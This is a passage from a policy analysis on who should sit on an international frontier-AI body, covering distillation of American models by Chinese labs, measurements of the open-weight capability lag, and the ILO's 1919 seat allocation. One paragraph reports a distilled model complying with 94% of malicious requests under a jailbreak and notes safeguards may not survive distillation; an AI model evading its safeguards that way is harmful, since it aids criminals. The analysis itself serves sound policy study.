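| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
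| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |

The smallest student, which can run on a laptop, scored three times as high as GPT-4o on the mathematics competition. But it did much worse than GPT-4o on science, where guessing would earn about 25. The students learned R1's way of working through a problem well but picked up less of its knowledge, partly because only about 10,000 of the examples came from science and engineering. All six learned from the same teacher's examples, but their mathematics scores ranged from 28.9 to 72.6, mostly rising with the size of the model DeepSeek started from. None matched R1 on any of these tests.

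DeepSeek also compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same base model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen. The version distilled from R1 scored 72.6 on the AIME, against 47.0 for the version given more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The distilled version also scored higher on science (62.1 against 55.0) and programming (57.2 against 40.2). For a model of this size, copying a strong teacher worked better than learning by trial and error, which by DeepSeek's account needed enormous computing power.

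The examples average about 5,400 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter model took roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute for V3's main training run. This excludes the compute Alibaba had already used to train the base model and the compute DeepSeek had used to create the teacher.

### The campaigns that American companies allege

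On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. It said the three had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its answer. OpenAI had made similar accusations to a congressional committee earlier that month, and Google has also reported such attempts.

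Anthropic made its next, larger accusation in a 10 June letter to two senators, which Reuters obtained and The Standard reported on. Anthropic blamed operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory for another 28.8 million exchanges, made through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Abilities it allegedly sought |
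|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agent work, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents, use of software tools |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Software engineering, agent work, long tasks |

In October the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank on technology and national security, gathered these disclosures in a report. The web version, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, gives a total of 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts. The exchange total equals Anthropic's 16 million from February plus the 28.8 million from June, so it is not a separate measurement. SCSP labels the figures allegations reported by the provider. Anthropic expressed high confidence in the February attributions and said other companies had seen some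 of the same actors on their systems, but the counts come from Anthropic's own records.

The accused companies have hardly answered. Alibaba didn't immediately respond to Reuters, and it hadn't responded to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times either. The newspaper's article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that the whole industry uses distillation.

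DeepSeek had addressed an older version of the charge in its R1 paper. It said that it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that it did not deliberately add text generated by OpenAI's models in the final phase of that training. It also admitted that some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly. The denial covers only the base model, while Anthropic's accusation is about later activity.

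### How the US government responded

In a White House memo on 23 April 2026, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that distillation campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reports that a State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

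The release of Kimi K3 in July led Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to threaten sanctions against laboratories that had built their models on "theft" (Fedasiuk, 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). A day later, Kratsios accused Moonshot of building a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that named the four companies Anthropic had accused, along with StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core" of the companies' development strategy. They were more cautious about the Chinese state, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the six companies responded to requests for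 comment. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

The legal basis for punishing unauthorised distillation is weaker than the word "theft" suggests. Toner describes the companies' complaint as a breach of their terms of service, which is a contractual violation, and Osmonbekov (2026) notes that current export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation. Fedasiuk thinks existing sanctions powers are enough if the government aims them at large-scale fraud rather than at distillation itself.

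### How much of the followers' progress distillation explains

Anthropic claimed in February that the followers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. Its chief executive, Amodei, argued in a July statement on open models that distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of the American frontier but can't make them match or surpass it. Mahmood went further in testimony to the House committee on competition with China, describing distillation as a way to create near-frontier models "without costly innovation".

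Other specialists give the Chinese laboratories more credit. Fedasiuk attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and considers Moonshot's work on groups of cooperating agents original. He expects that ending large-scale distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. Chan, who testified to the same House committee, described original Chinese work on compressing models, including a Moonshot model designed to run with 4-bit numbers, and this kind of engineering doesn't come from a teacher model's answers.

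SCSP accepts that Chinese engineering gains are real, and warns that convergence between American and Chinese models "does not establish causation". Its own chart supports the warning. The chart uses values that SCSP read by eye from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on more than 50 benchmarks. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. According to the September advisory, the campaigns began in late 2024. Most of the catching up therefore came before the campaigns, and the gap widened during the first year they were reportedly under way. Earlier unnoticed copying could explain some of the early catching up, as could the AI-written text on the web that DeepSeek mentioned. The gap might also have widened more without distillation. But the index doesn't support the simple claim that the campaigns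 closed the gap.

DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number of examples it used to make its six small models. That is enough to improve a particular skill, but very little for building a general model. Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges would contain about 150 billion tokens if they were as long as DeepSeek's examples. That is far more than DeepSeek needed for fine-tuning, but only 1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which it trained V3. So even the largest alleged campaign could supply only the later stages of training, and a company would still have to train a strong base model or download one.

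Counting exchanges can also understate the effect of distillation. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers, and that distillers also generate practice tasks for reinforcement learning. A student model trained this way learns from its own attempts and doesn't have to imitate the teacher, so the teacher's ability no longer clearly limits the student's.

This is a problem for Amodei's claim that distillation can't let China catch up. A model trained only to imitate another usually ends up somewhat weaker than its teacher, as all six of DeepSeek's student models did. But DeepSeek expected that adding reinforcement learning could improve those models substantially, and a serious laboratory would add it. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on some of Moonshot's published tests. Even if Kratsios is right that Moonshot copied Fable, K3 came out only a few weeks after Fable 5, so the copying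 could have affected little more than the end of K3's training.

DeepSeek's comparison on the Qwen model is the best controlled evidence here, but it measures only how much a small student gains from a much larger teacher on reasoning tests. It doesn't show how much of K3's ability came from Claude. To find that out, somebody would have to train K3 again without Claude's answers, and only Moonshot has the data to do that. A smaller experiment in the R1 paper shows that a teacher isn't always necessary. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model released in August 2024, before OpenAI had published any reasoning model to copy. The model's AIME score rose to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary tuned version.

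Distillation probably saves followers months of work on specific skills, especially coding and agent work, which most of the alleged campaigns targeted. The evidence doesn't support the stronger view that followers would have little capability without it. Anthropic has an interest in promoting that view, because it sells the models that were allegedly distilled and wants tighter controls on chips. The Chinese companies have an interest in denying it, and they haven't published enough about their training data to settle the question.

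### Having an ability and being able to advance it

If a student model learns well from a teacher's answers how to find software vulnerabilities, it can be as useful to a criminal as the teacher. It may be more dangerous, because copying a teacher's skills doesn't automatically copy its safeguards. Some safeguards are filters and account checks on the owner's servers. The teacher may also be trained to refuse certain requests, but the student learns to do this only if its examples include refusals. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a US government test in which a version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Nobody has shown that distillation caused that difference, but it gives an idea of how far models of similar skill can differ in safety.

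There is also some evidence that teacher models' outputs are used in ways the models' owners would forbid. SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) summarises a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patent applications. The review found that several institutions linked to the military had used the outputs of American models. These documents show what researchers tried, but not necessarily what the armed forces use.

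A body worried about such harms should test what a company's models can do. A company that distills well would pass, and should, because its model is dangerous however it got its abilities. But a distilled model can look better on tests than in ordinary use. According to ASIS International, Kratsios's memo described the products only as appearing to perform comparably "on select benchmarks". A membership test would therefore need private tasks that nobody could train for.

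The same distiller might fail a test of what it can build. It has the teacher's answers but not the experiments, training tasks and failures that led to them, and it may not know how to produce an ability that no existing model has. DeepSeek made a similar distinction in its R1 paper, which called distillation economical and effective but said that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

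Which test is right depends on what the members are supposed to agree to. Suppose the leading developers agree to stop training more capable models for a year. A company that can only distil would soon stall too, because it would have nothing new to copy, so the agreement would lose little if that company didn't sign. But the agreement would be worthless without a company that can build more capable models itself, because that company would use the year to take the lead. Whether such a pause needs Moonshot and DeepSeek as members therefore depends on how much of their models' ability comes from distillation, which is disputed.

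I doubt a council would settle that dispute well. The evidence consists of server records held by American companies and training records held by Chinese ones. If Anthropic were already a member, it would supply the evidence for excluding a competitor. The competitor could clear itself only by opening its training data to its rivals.

The answer can also change within a year or two. Wildeford argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that distillation can give a company a better starting point for developing later models, particularly as AI systems do more of the research. Moonshot is already hard to classify because the US government accuses it of copying, but it also trained K3 and improved it with its own reinforcement learning. A list that classified Moonshot only as a copier would probably be wrong by now.

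### When the teacher is withdrawn

If a teacher's owner cuts off a distiller, the distiller's models keep what they have already learned, but the distiller can't learn from the owner's next model. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model during MiniMax's alleged distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A company that depends on new releases in this way would stay close to the frontier only as long as it could access them.

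We have only forecasts of how far followers would fall behind. Anthropic's *2028* suggests that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, but only if they both stop distillation and close the gaps in chip controls. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, also citing both chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. Neither forecast isolates the effect of losing access to the teacher model. The suspension of foreign access to Fable 5 in June 2026 doesn't isolate it either, because it lasted only a few weeks and Anthropic already refused to sell to Chinese companies.

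Companies may not be able to stop distillation completely. Fedasiuk points out that anyone with a model's outputs, including a legitimate customer, can turn them into training data. The September advisory recommends that companies quietly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers who are wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way of knowing it.

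Companies that are behind can also train on models other than the leader's. Anyone can run Kimi K3 on rented chips and train on its answers, and no American company can prevent it. A newcomer that is two years behind gains almost as much from K3 as it would from Claude. Cutting off access to the leading models therefore has the most effect on the few companies already close to the leader, which are also the nearest to qualifying under a relative criterion. The sitting members would own the best models and decide who may use them, so they could keep a rival off the list without voting on its admission.

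## Measuring the gap, and what it does to a membership list

A relative criterion such as "within six months of the leader" works only if somebody can measure how many months behind each developer is. Several groups have estimated this lag for open-weight models, and their results for 2026 range from about two months to ten. The spread comes mostly from choices about what to test, which models to compare and how to treat a near tie, and each of those choices would also change who qualifies for membership.

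### How to compute a lag

Let *L*(*t*) be the best score that any leading developer's released models had reached by date *t*. If a follower releases a model with score *S* on date *D*, then

lag = *D* − *T*, where *T* is the earliest date on which *L*(*T*) ≥ *S*.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this formula to scores from Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, so GLM-5.2's lag was 3.4 months. But the best closed model on the index, Claude Fable 5, already stood at 60. The formula gives the age of the level that a follower has just reached. It doesn't give the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which nobody can know until it gets there.

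The difference can be large. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research group Epoch AI. The first leading model to reach that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November 2025, which makes the lag five months. But Kimi K2.6 was also the first open-weight model to match GPT-5, which OpenAI had released more than eight months earlier. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the leading models barely improved between August and November 2025, so a model that passed GPT-5 was only five months behind.

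Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4, or 7.8 points higher. The leading models had taken eight and a half months to gain the 9.4 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. At that pace, a 7.8-point gap equals about seven months of progress, two months more than the formula gives.

### The published estimates

Epoch has estimated the average lag twice on the ECI, and its *Open-weight models* page gives separate figures for cyber capability and for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also compared open and closed models on cyber tasks. The table also includes a comparison of public and private benchmarks from spring 2026.

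| Yardstick | Period or date | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| ECI (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| ECI (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Cyber tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
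| Furniture assembly test (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber version of the ECI (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

### Why they differ

The rise from three months to four on the ECI means little. The October 2025 estimate was really 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3, and Epoch AI averaged it over almost three years in which the gap sometimes closed. For instance, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model from July 2024 until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

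The rule for near ties matters more. For its 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and found the most recent date when the world's best model was not significantly better. To test significance, it resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated every model's score each time. If the open model beat the older leader in at least 5% of the resamples, Epoch counted it as having caught up, which resolved almost any doubt in the follower's favor. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six. A body with a six-month limit could therefore admit or reject the same company depending on which rule it used.

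The measured lag also depends on when it is measured. Between open releases, it grows by a day every day. Kimi K2.6 was five months behind when it came out and more than six months behind by 28 May. yaroslavvb measures each record-setting open model at its release, when its lag is shortest, while Epoch averages the lag over all the days between releases.

One model can have very different lags on different scales, even on the same day. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, was three and a half months behind on ECI scores, because the first leading model to reach its level was OpenAI's o1-preview in September. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, averaged four benchmarks and found V3 roughly level with GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. yaroslavvb matched V3 with Claude 3 Opus and got 9.8 months. The index behind yaroslavvb's figure uses today's hardest tests,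 on which older models score low, so a small difference in score can move the matching date by months.

Estimates of the gap differ most between public and private benchmarks. The questions on a private benchmark are secret, so developers can't train on them. The 2026 comparison set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, on each of 17 benchmarks and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open model doing so. This produced about 110 intervals. The gap was nearly twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. On both, it was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and then grew.

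The lag is probably longer on private tests because developers of open models tune them more heavily to public tests, or fail to keep the questions out of their training data. Epoch AI suspects the same and warns that its own estimate may therefore be too low. But the private figure could be too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosts, and a badly configured host lowers a model's score. Some private tests were also not fully private, which mostly helped closed models. OpenAI, for example, had access to FrontierMath, one of the mathematics tests. Eight to ten months is therefore better treated as an upper estimate of the lag in general ability than as the true lag.

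The lag can disappear when a developer picks its own tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 19 wins for Moonshot's Kimi K3 over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, though Moonshot conceded that K3 was weaker overall.

Lag also depends on which ability is tested. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on narrow cyber tasks, performing about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. It was seven months behind on AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. There it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for earlier open models, so by its tests open models were catching up. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any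 open-weight model at its release, but was "significantly less capable" than the best closed American models.

### Open against closed, and China against the United States

All these estimates compare open models with closed ones, whatever country they come from. A body of states would instead need to compare the best Chinese model with the best American one. In 2026 the two comparisons gave similar answers because China's best models were mostly open-weight and America's best were closed. But Alibaba doesn't publish the weights of every model, and sells access to Qwen3.7-Max only through its own service. American open-weight models also tend to be further behind than Chinese ones. The highest-scoring American one in Epoch's table, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from August 2025, has 140.8, against 151.6 for Kimi K2.6, though Epoch hasn't scored Google's newer Gemma 4.

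The two gaps could diverge quickly. If Beijing stopped Chinese companies from publishing weights, the best open-weight model would soon fall much further behind, while China might remain as close to the United States as before. An official who took a one-year lag in open models to be China's lag would then remove from the list a state that could still build near-frontier models.

Ahmed forecasts that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind if chip controls tighten and there is a crackdown on distillation. This is a forecast about countries, while the estimate of eight to ten months on private benchmarks compares open with closed models today, so the forecast doesn't support the estimate. There was also no sign of so wide a gap in October 2026, when only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Willison.

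### Models that nobody outside has tested

The estimates also cover only the public frontier, meaning the best released models, and leading laboratories hold stronger ones. Epoch AI gives this as a second reason its estimate may be too low, since closed laboratories sometimes withhold their best models for safety or commercial reasons. Claude Mythos Preview was one of two models whose jump in cyber abilities in April 2026 prompted international warnings, according to AISI. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, and it doesn't appear in Epoch's table of scores.

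A model can also exist for months before its release. OpenAI published results for an early version of o3 in December 2024 but didn't release the model until April 2025. The lag formula counts from the April release. The first open-weight model to reach o3's ECI score was Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, nine months after o3's release and thirteen months after the first results.

The true gap is probably longer than the public one, because companies that publish weights have had a strong reason to release quickly, while a closed laboratory can use its best model internally. This isn't certain, since followers may have unreleased models too. A membership body couldn't determine the true gap from public tests. It would have to inspect the laboratories or believe what they said about themselves, and a company could avoid the obligations of membership by keeping its best model off the market.

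### A worked membership list

We can use Epoch's table to see how the two kinds of criterion would have worked. Suppose a developer "holds" frontier capability if it has trained and released a model with a high enough ECI score. The absolute criterion is a score of 150, which means "at least as good as GPT-5". GPT-5 scores exactly 150 and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly 130, apparently because Epoch uses these two models to fix the scale. Under the relative criterion, a developer's best score must at least match the best score anyone had reached six months before.

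| Date | Developers at 150 or above | Score needed under the six-month rule | Developers that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | OpenAI | 142.8 | OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Anthropic |
| 31 December 2025 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 148.1 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic |
| 30 April 2026 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Moonshot, Alibaba | 150.2 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Moonshot |
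| 28 May 2026 | The same seven | 153.5 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI |

The absolute list grew from one member to seven in eight months. Moonshot qualified with Kimi K2.6 at 151.6 and Alibaba with Qwen 3.6 Max Preview at 150.2. Z.ai just missed, with 149.9. Anthropic had also just missed in November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9, and would not have qualified until Opus 4.6 in February. A body for frontier AI would therefore have lacked one of the three or four most important developers for half a year.

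The relative list changed less in size but more in membership. A six-month rule is in effect an absolute rule whose threshold stays six months behind the leaders. In August 2025 the threshold was still o1's level, so five companies met it. By late May 2026 it had risen to Gemini 3 Pro's level, and only American companies still met it.

Under this rule, Moonshot would have gained and lost its seat twice in less than four months. Kimi K2.5 would have brought it in on 27 January 2026, and the rising threshold would have removed it on 7 February. Kimi K2.6 would have brought it back on 20 April, and it would have lost its seat again on 18 May. Its models hadn't got worse on either removal date. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July, would almost certainly have brought it back again.

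A list of states would be shorter but not much steadier. Under the absolute criterion, China would have joined the United States on 20 April 2026 and stayed. Under the relative criterion, it would have lost its seat three times between October 2025 and May 2026 and regained it twice, and no treaty could work with membership changing that often. No other country comes close on either criterion. The best score from any other country is 135.4, for Mistral Medium 3, a French model from May 2025, although Epoch hasn't scored Mistral's later models.

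The length of the window matters as much as the choice of a relative rule. On 28 May 2026, a three-month limit would have admitted two developers, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Six months would have admitted five, nine months seven, and twelve months nine, adding Z.ai and MiniMax. There is no technical reason to prefer one of these limits, so the founding members would have to choose one knowing which developers each would admit.

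### Scores too uncertain to decide a seat

All of this ignores the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the threshold of 150. On 30 April 2026, only four developers had a model whose whole interval was above 150, and six more had a model whose interval included 150.

| Developer | Model | ECI score | Confidence interval | Passes at 150? |
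|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 155.8 to 167.5 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 154.4 to 164.9 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 153.1 to 164.1 | Yes |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 151.5 to 163.7 | Yes |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 154.3 | 148.0 to 160.7 | Undecided |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 148.4 to 159.3 | Undecided |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | 150.2 | 147.0 to 159.1 | Undecided |
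| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 147.6 to 157.1 | Undecided |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.5 | 147.4 | 143.6 to 154.3 | Undecided |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | 143.3 to 152.5 | Undecided |

A body that required near certainty would have had four members, and one that admitted every plausible candidate would have had ten. All four are American, and five of the other six are Chinese. The burden of proof would therefore determine whether the list included any Chinese companies, though whoever wrote that rule would present it as a technical detail.

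The intervals probably exaggerate the uncertainty. Nearly all of them extend much further up than down, which suggests that a resample that raises one model's score tends to raise the others too. Epoch therefore compares two models within the same resample. A body could do the same and check whether Kimi K2.6 beats GPT-5 in most resamples, which is a better test than whether its score exceeds a fixed number. This would settle some cases, but it wouldn't help much with Alibaba, which led GPT-5 by 0.2 points and missed the six-month list of 30 April by less than 0.1.

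Scores also change after publication. In October 2025 Epoch gave the original Kimi K2 a score of 134.8, and by May 2026 the same model had 140.6. New benchmark results and changes to the calculation can shift a score even when the model hasn't changed. At the leaders' recent pace, 5.8 points is about five months of progress. The dated lists above use the May 2026 scores, so an official working in August 2025 would have seen different numbers and might have drawn up a different list.

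Epoch's table omits some models and developers. DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, but the table had no ECI score for it a month later, so an older model represents DeepSeek above. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put V4 Pro at 52 on its own index, just below Kimi K2.6 at 54. Xiaomi tied with Kimi K2.6 on that index but isn't in Epoch's table, so a body that relied on Epoch would have overlooked a company level with one of its members.

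### What a steady lag does to each list

Suppose that a leader first reaches some level of capability on date *t*₀, and that each follower *i* reaches every level ℓᵢ months after the leader. On a later date *t*, the absolute list contains every developer with

ℓᵢ ≤ *t* − *t*₀,

while a relative list with a window of *w* months contains every developer with

ℓᵢ ≤ *w*.

The right-hand side of the first condition grows every month, so the absolute list keeps growing until it includes everyone still competing. The second condition doesn't change, so the relative list would stay the same length if lags were steady. Real lags vary, so the six-month list had between three and six members on the four dates above, but it showed no tendency to grow.

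The absolute list grows whether the lag is three months or nine, because a longer lag only delays the newcomers. The list would stay short for good only if diffusion slowed so much that followers kept falling further behind, or if they gave up.

A relative list stays short because it leaves out capable developers. By late May 2026, the six-month rule had excluded Moonshot and Alibaba, though each had a model that scored higher than any model in the world had the previous summer. These lists count only the companies that trained the models, not everyone who runs a copy of a model such as Kimi K2.6.

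Supporters of a relative rule can argue that old dangers matter less. After the leaders reach a new level, defenders have six months to patch software and prepare, and they have better models than the followers do. This is plausible for some cyberattacks but much less so for biological weapons, where defences take far longer to build.

Even in cyber security the argument has limits. A follower that is always seven months behind the leader would fail a six-month test every time and still acquire each dangerous ability seven months later. Z.ai was in about this position in October 2026, when Epoch AI found its open-weight GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capability. Later that month Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but hadn't yet reached users, and turn them into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.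 A body that admitted only developers within six months of the frontier in cyber capability would probably have had no seat for Z.ai, and no agreement with it about what to test before publishing its next model.

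## The International Labour Organization's states of "chief industrial importance"

The International Labour Organization (ILO), which writes international rules on working conditions, has reserved seats for the leading industrial states since 1919. Its members have argued over how to measure industrial importance for almost as long, and the list has changed several times as economies grew and states joined and left. No AI body is old enough to have a comparable record.

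### Eight seats without a definition

The Treaty of Versailles set up the ILO alongside the League of Nations. Article 393 put the organisation under a Governing Body of 24 people: twelve for governments, six for employers and six for workers. According to the US State Department's annotated text of the treaty, *Chapter I.—Organisation (Art. 387 to 399)*, eight of the twelve government seats went to the members "of the chief industrial importance". The other governments elected the remaining four. The Council of the League would settle any disagreement about which members belonged among the eight.

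The phrase "chief industrial importance" was a compromise, and the treaty didn't define it. Britain first wanted permanent seats for the five main victors of the war: the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan. The Belgian delegate, Emile Vandervelde, led the opposition. Von Gretschaninow (1935) recounts in *Die acht Staaten von größter wirtschaftlicher Bedeutung im Verwaltungsrat der Internationalen Arbeitsorganisation* that the smaller states would accept privileged seats only for countries whose importance was directly connected with the ILO's work. Britain then proposed the industrial wording.

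A state held this capability if the industry was on its own territory. Unlike the absolute and relative criteria for AI developers, the rule ranked the candidates and took the top eight. Such a list can't grow as capability spreads, so each newcomer has to replace a sitting member.

### How the first eight got their seats

Gidney (2022), in *The Development Dichotomy*, reconstructs what happened next from archives in London, Delhi and Geneva. A committee meeting in London in 1919 chose seven indicators. Four were totals: the industrial workforce (*A*), the length of railways (*B*), the horsepower used in industry (*C*) and the size of the merchant fleet (*D*). Three were ratios: the industrial share of the population (*E*), railway length relative to land area (*F*) and horsepower per head (*G*). The leading state on each indicator scored 100, and the others scored in proportion. Three of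 the totals counted double, so that

score = 2(*A* + *C* + *D*) + *B* + *E* + *F* + *G*.

The committee named the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Belgium, Japan and Switzerland. All five victors from Britain's original proposal were on the list, and only the United States and Japan were outside Europe.

The formula had little to do with this result. When officials pressed the British member of the committee, he admitted that the committee had lacked the data to do the calculation before the ILO's first conference. It had instead picked states "popularly supposed to be of chief industrial importance". The committee justified Switzerland's seat by the country's historic role in labour regulation, and Japan's partly by its status as a great power. When it became clear that the United States wouldn't join, the Governing Body lent the American seat to Denmark because it wanted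 a northern European country, although several states, including India, scored higher.

### India's challenge

India was a British colony but had its own membership of the League and the ILO. Edwin Montagu, the British cabinet minister responsible for India, appointed its delegation, which consisted mostly of colonial officials and Indians loyal to British rule. The delegation filed a complaint within days of the selection.

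Montagu argued that the ILO should count the workers its rules would affect, not how efficiently they worked. The delegation wanted the count to include farm workers and artisans, and wanted a second Asian country on the Governing Body. Twenty Latin American states and the South African delegate also protested against the near-monopoly of European states. But the American representative opposed a seat for either India or Canada, because many Americans already resented the British Empire's six votes in the new organisations.

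India took its complaint to the League Council in January 1920. That August, the Council declined to change the Governing Body before its first term ended in 1922. India then tried the League's Assembly, where a committee decided that it had no jurisdiction. The Indian delegation also threatened to cut India's financial contribution. Its argument was hard to dismiss because the League charged India as a first-class state on the basis of its population, while the ILO wouldn't count it among the eight states of chief industrial importance.

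### Totals against ratios

In 1921 the ILO worked out the scores properly for 18 states, leaving out the United States. The table gives the first nine and Sweden, from the figures Gidney reproduces. The columns for totals and ratios are simple sums, before any doubling.

| State | Industrial workers (millions) | Railways (thousand km) | Four totals | Three ratios | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
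| Britain | 13 | 38.2 | 359.6 | 194.9 | 854.5 |
| Germany | 12 | 58 | 262.4 | 144.5 | 578.7 |
| France | 8 | 59.7 | 233.7 | 149.5 | 523.6 |
| Canada | 1.25 | 64 | 136.2 | 118.7 | 291.1 |
| Italy | 5.47 | 22 | 113.8 | 89.2 | 282.4 |
| Belgium | 1.36 | 9.6 | 39.7 | 209.9 | 274.4 |
| Japan | 5 | 15.6 | 110.2 | 59.2 | 254.2 |
| India | 8 | 59.1 | 165.5 | 13.75 | 252.45 |
| Switzerland | 1 | 5 | 22.5 | 176.4 | 213.5 |
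| Sweden | 0.6 | 15.1 | 47.1 | 107.2 | 177.8 |

India had eight times as many industrial workers as Switzerland and twelve times as much railway, but Switzerland had about fifty times as much horsepower per head. India ranked fourth of the 18 on the totals alone and seventeenth on the ratios alone, ahead of only Brazil. Switzerland ranked seventeenth on the totals and third on the ratios.

A list based on the totals would have named Britain, Germany, France, India, Canada, Italy, Japan and Argentina. One based on the ratios would have named Belgium, Britain, Switzerland, Norway, France, Germany, Canada and Czechoslovakia, leaving out Italy and Japan. Only four states are on both lists. Totals were the right measure if the ILO needed the consent of the countries that employed the most workers, and ratios were right if it wanted guidance from the most industrially developed countries.

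After the committee had settled on a mixture of the two, India's rank could still move several places depending on two smaller choices. One was the definition of an industrial worker. India claimed 20 million, but the ILO counted 8 million because it left out artisans and most farm workers. The higher figure would have put India first in the world on that indicator and raised its weighted score to roughly 340, enough for fourth place overall.

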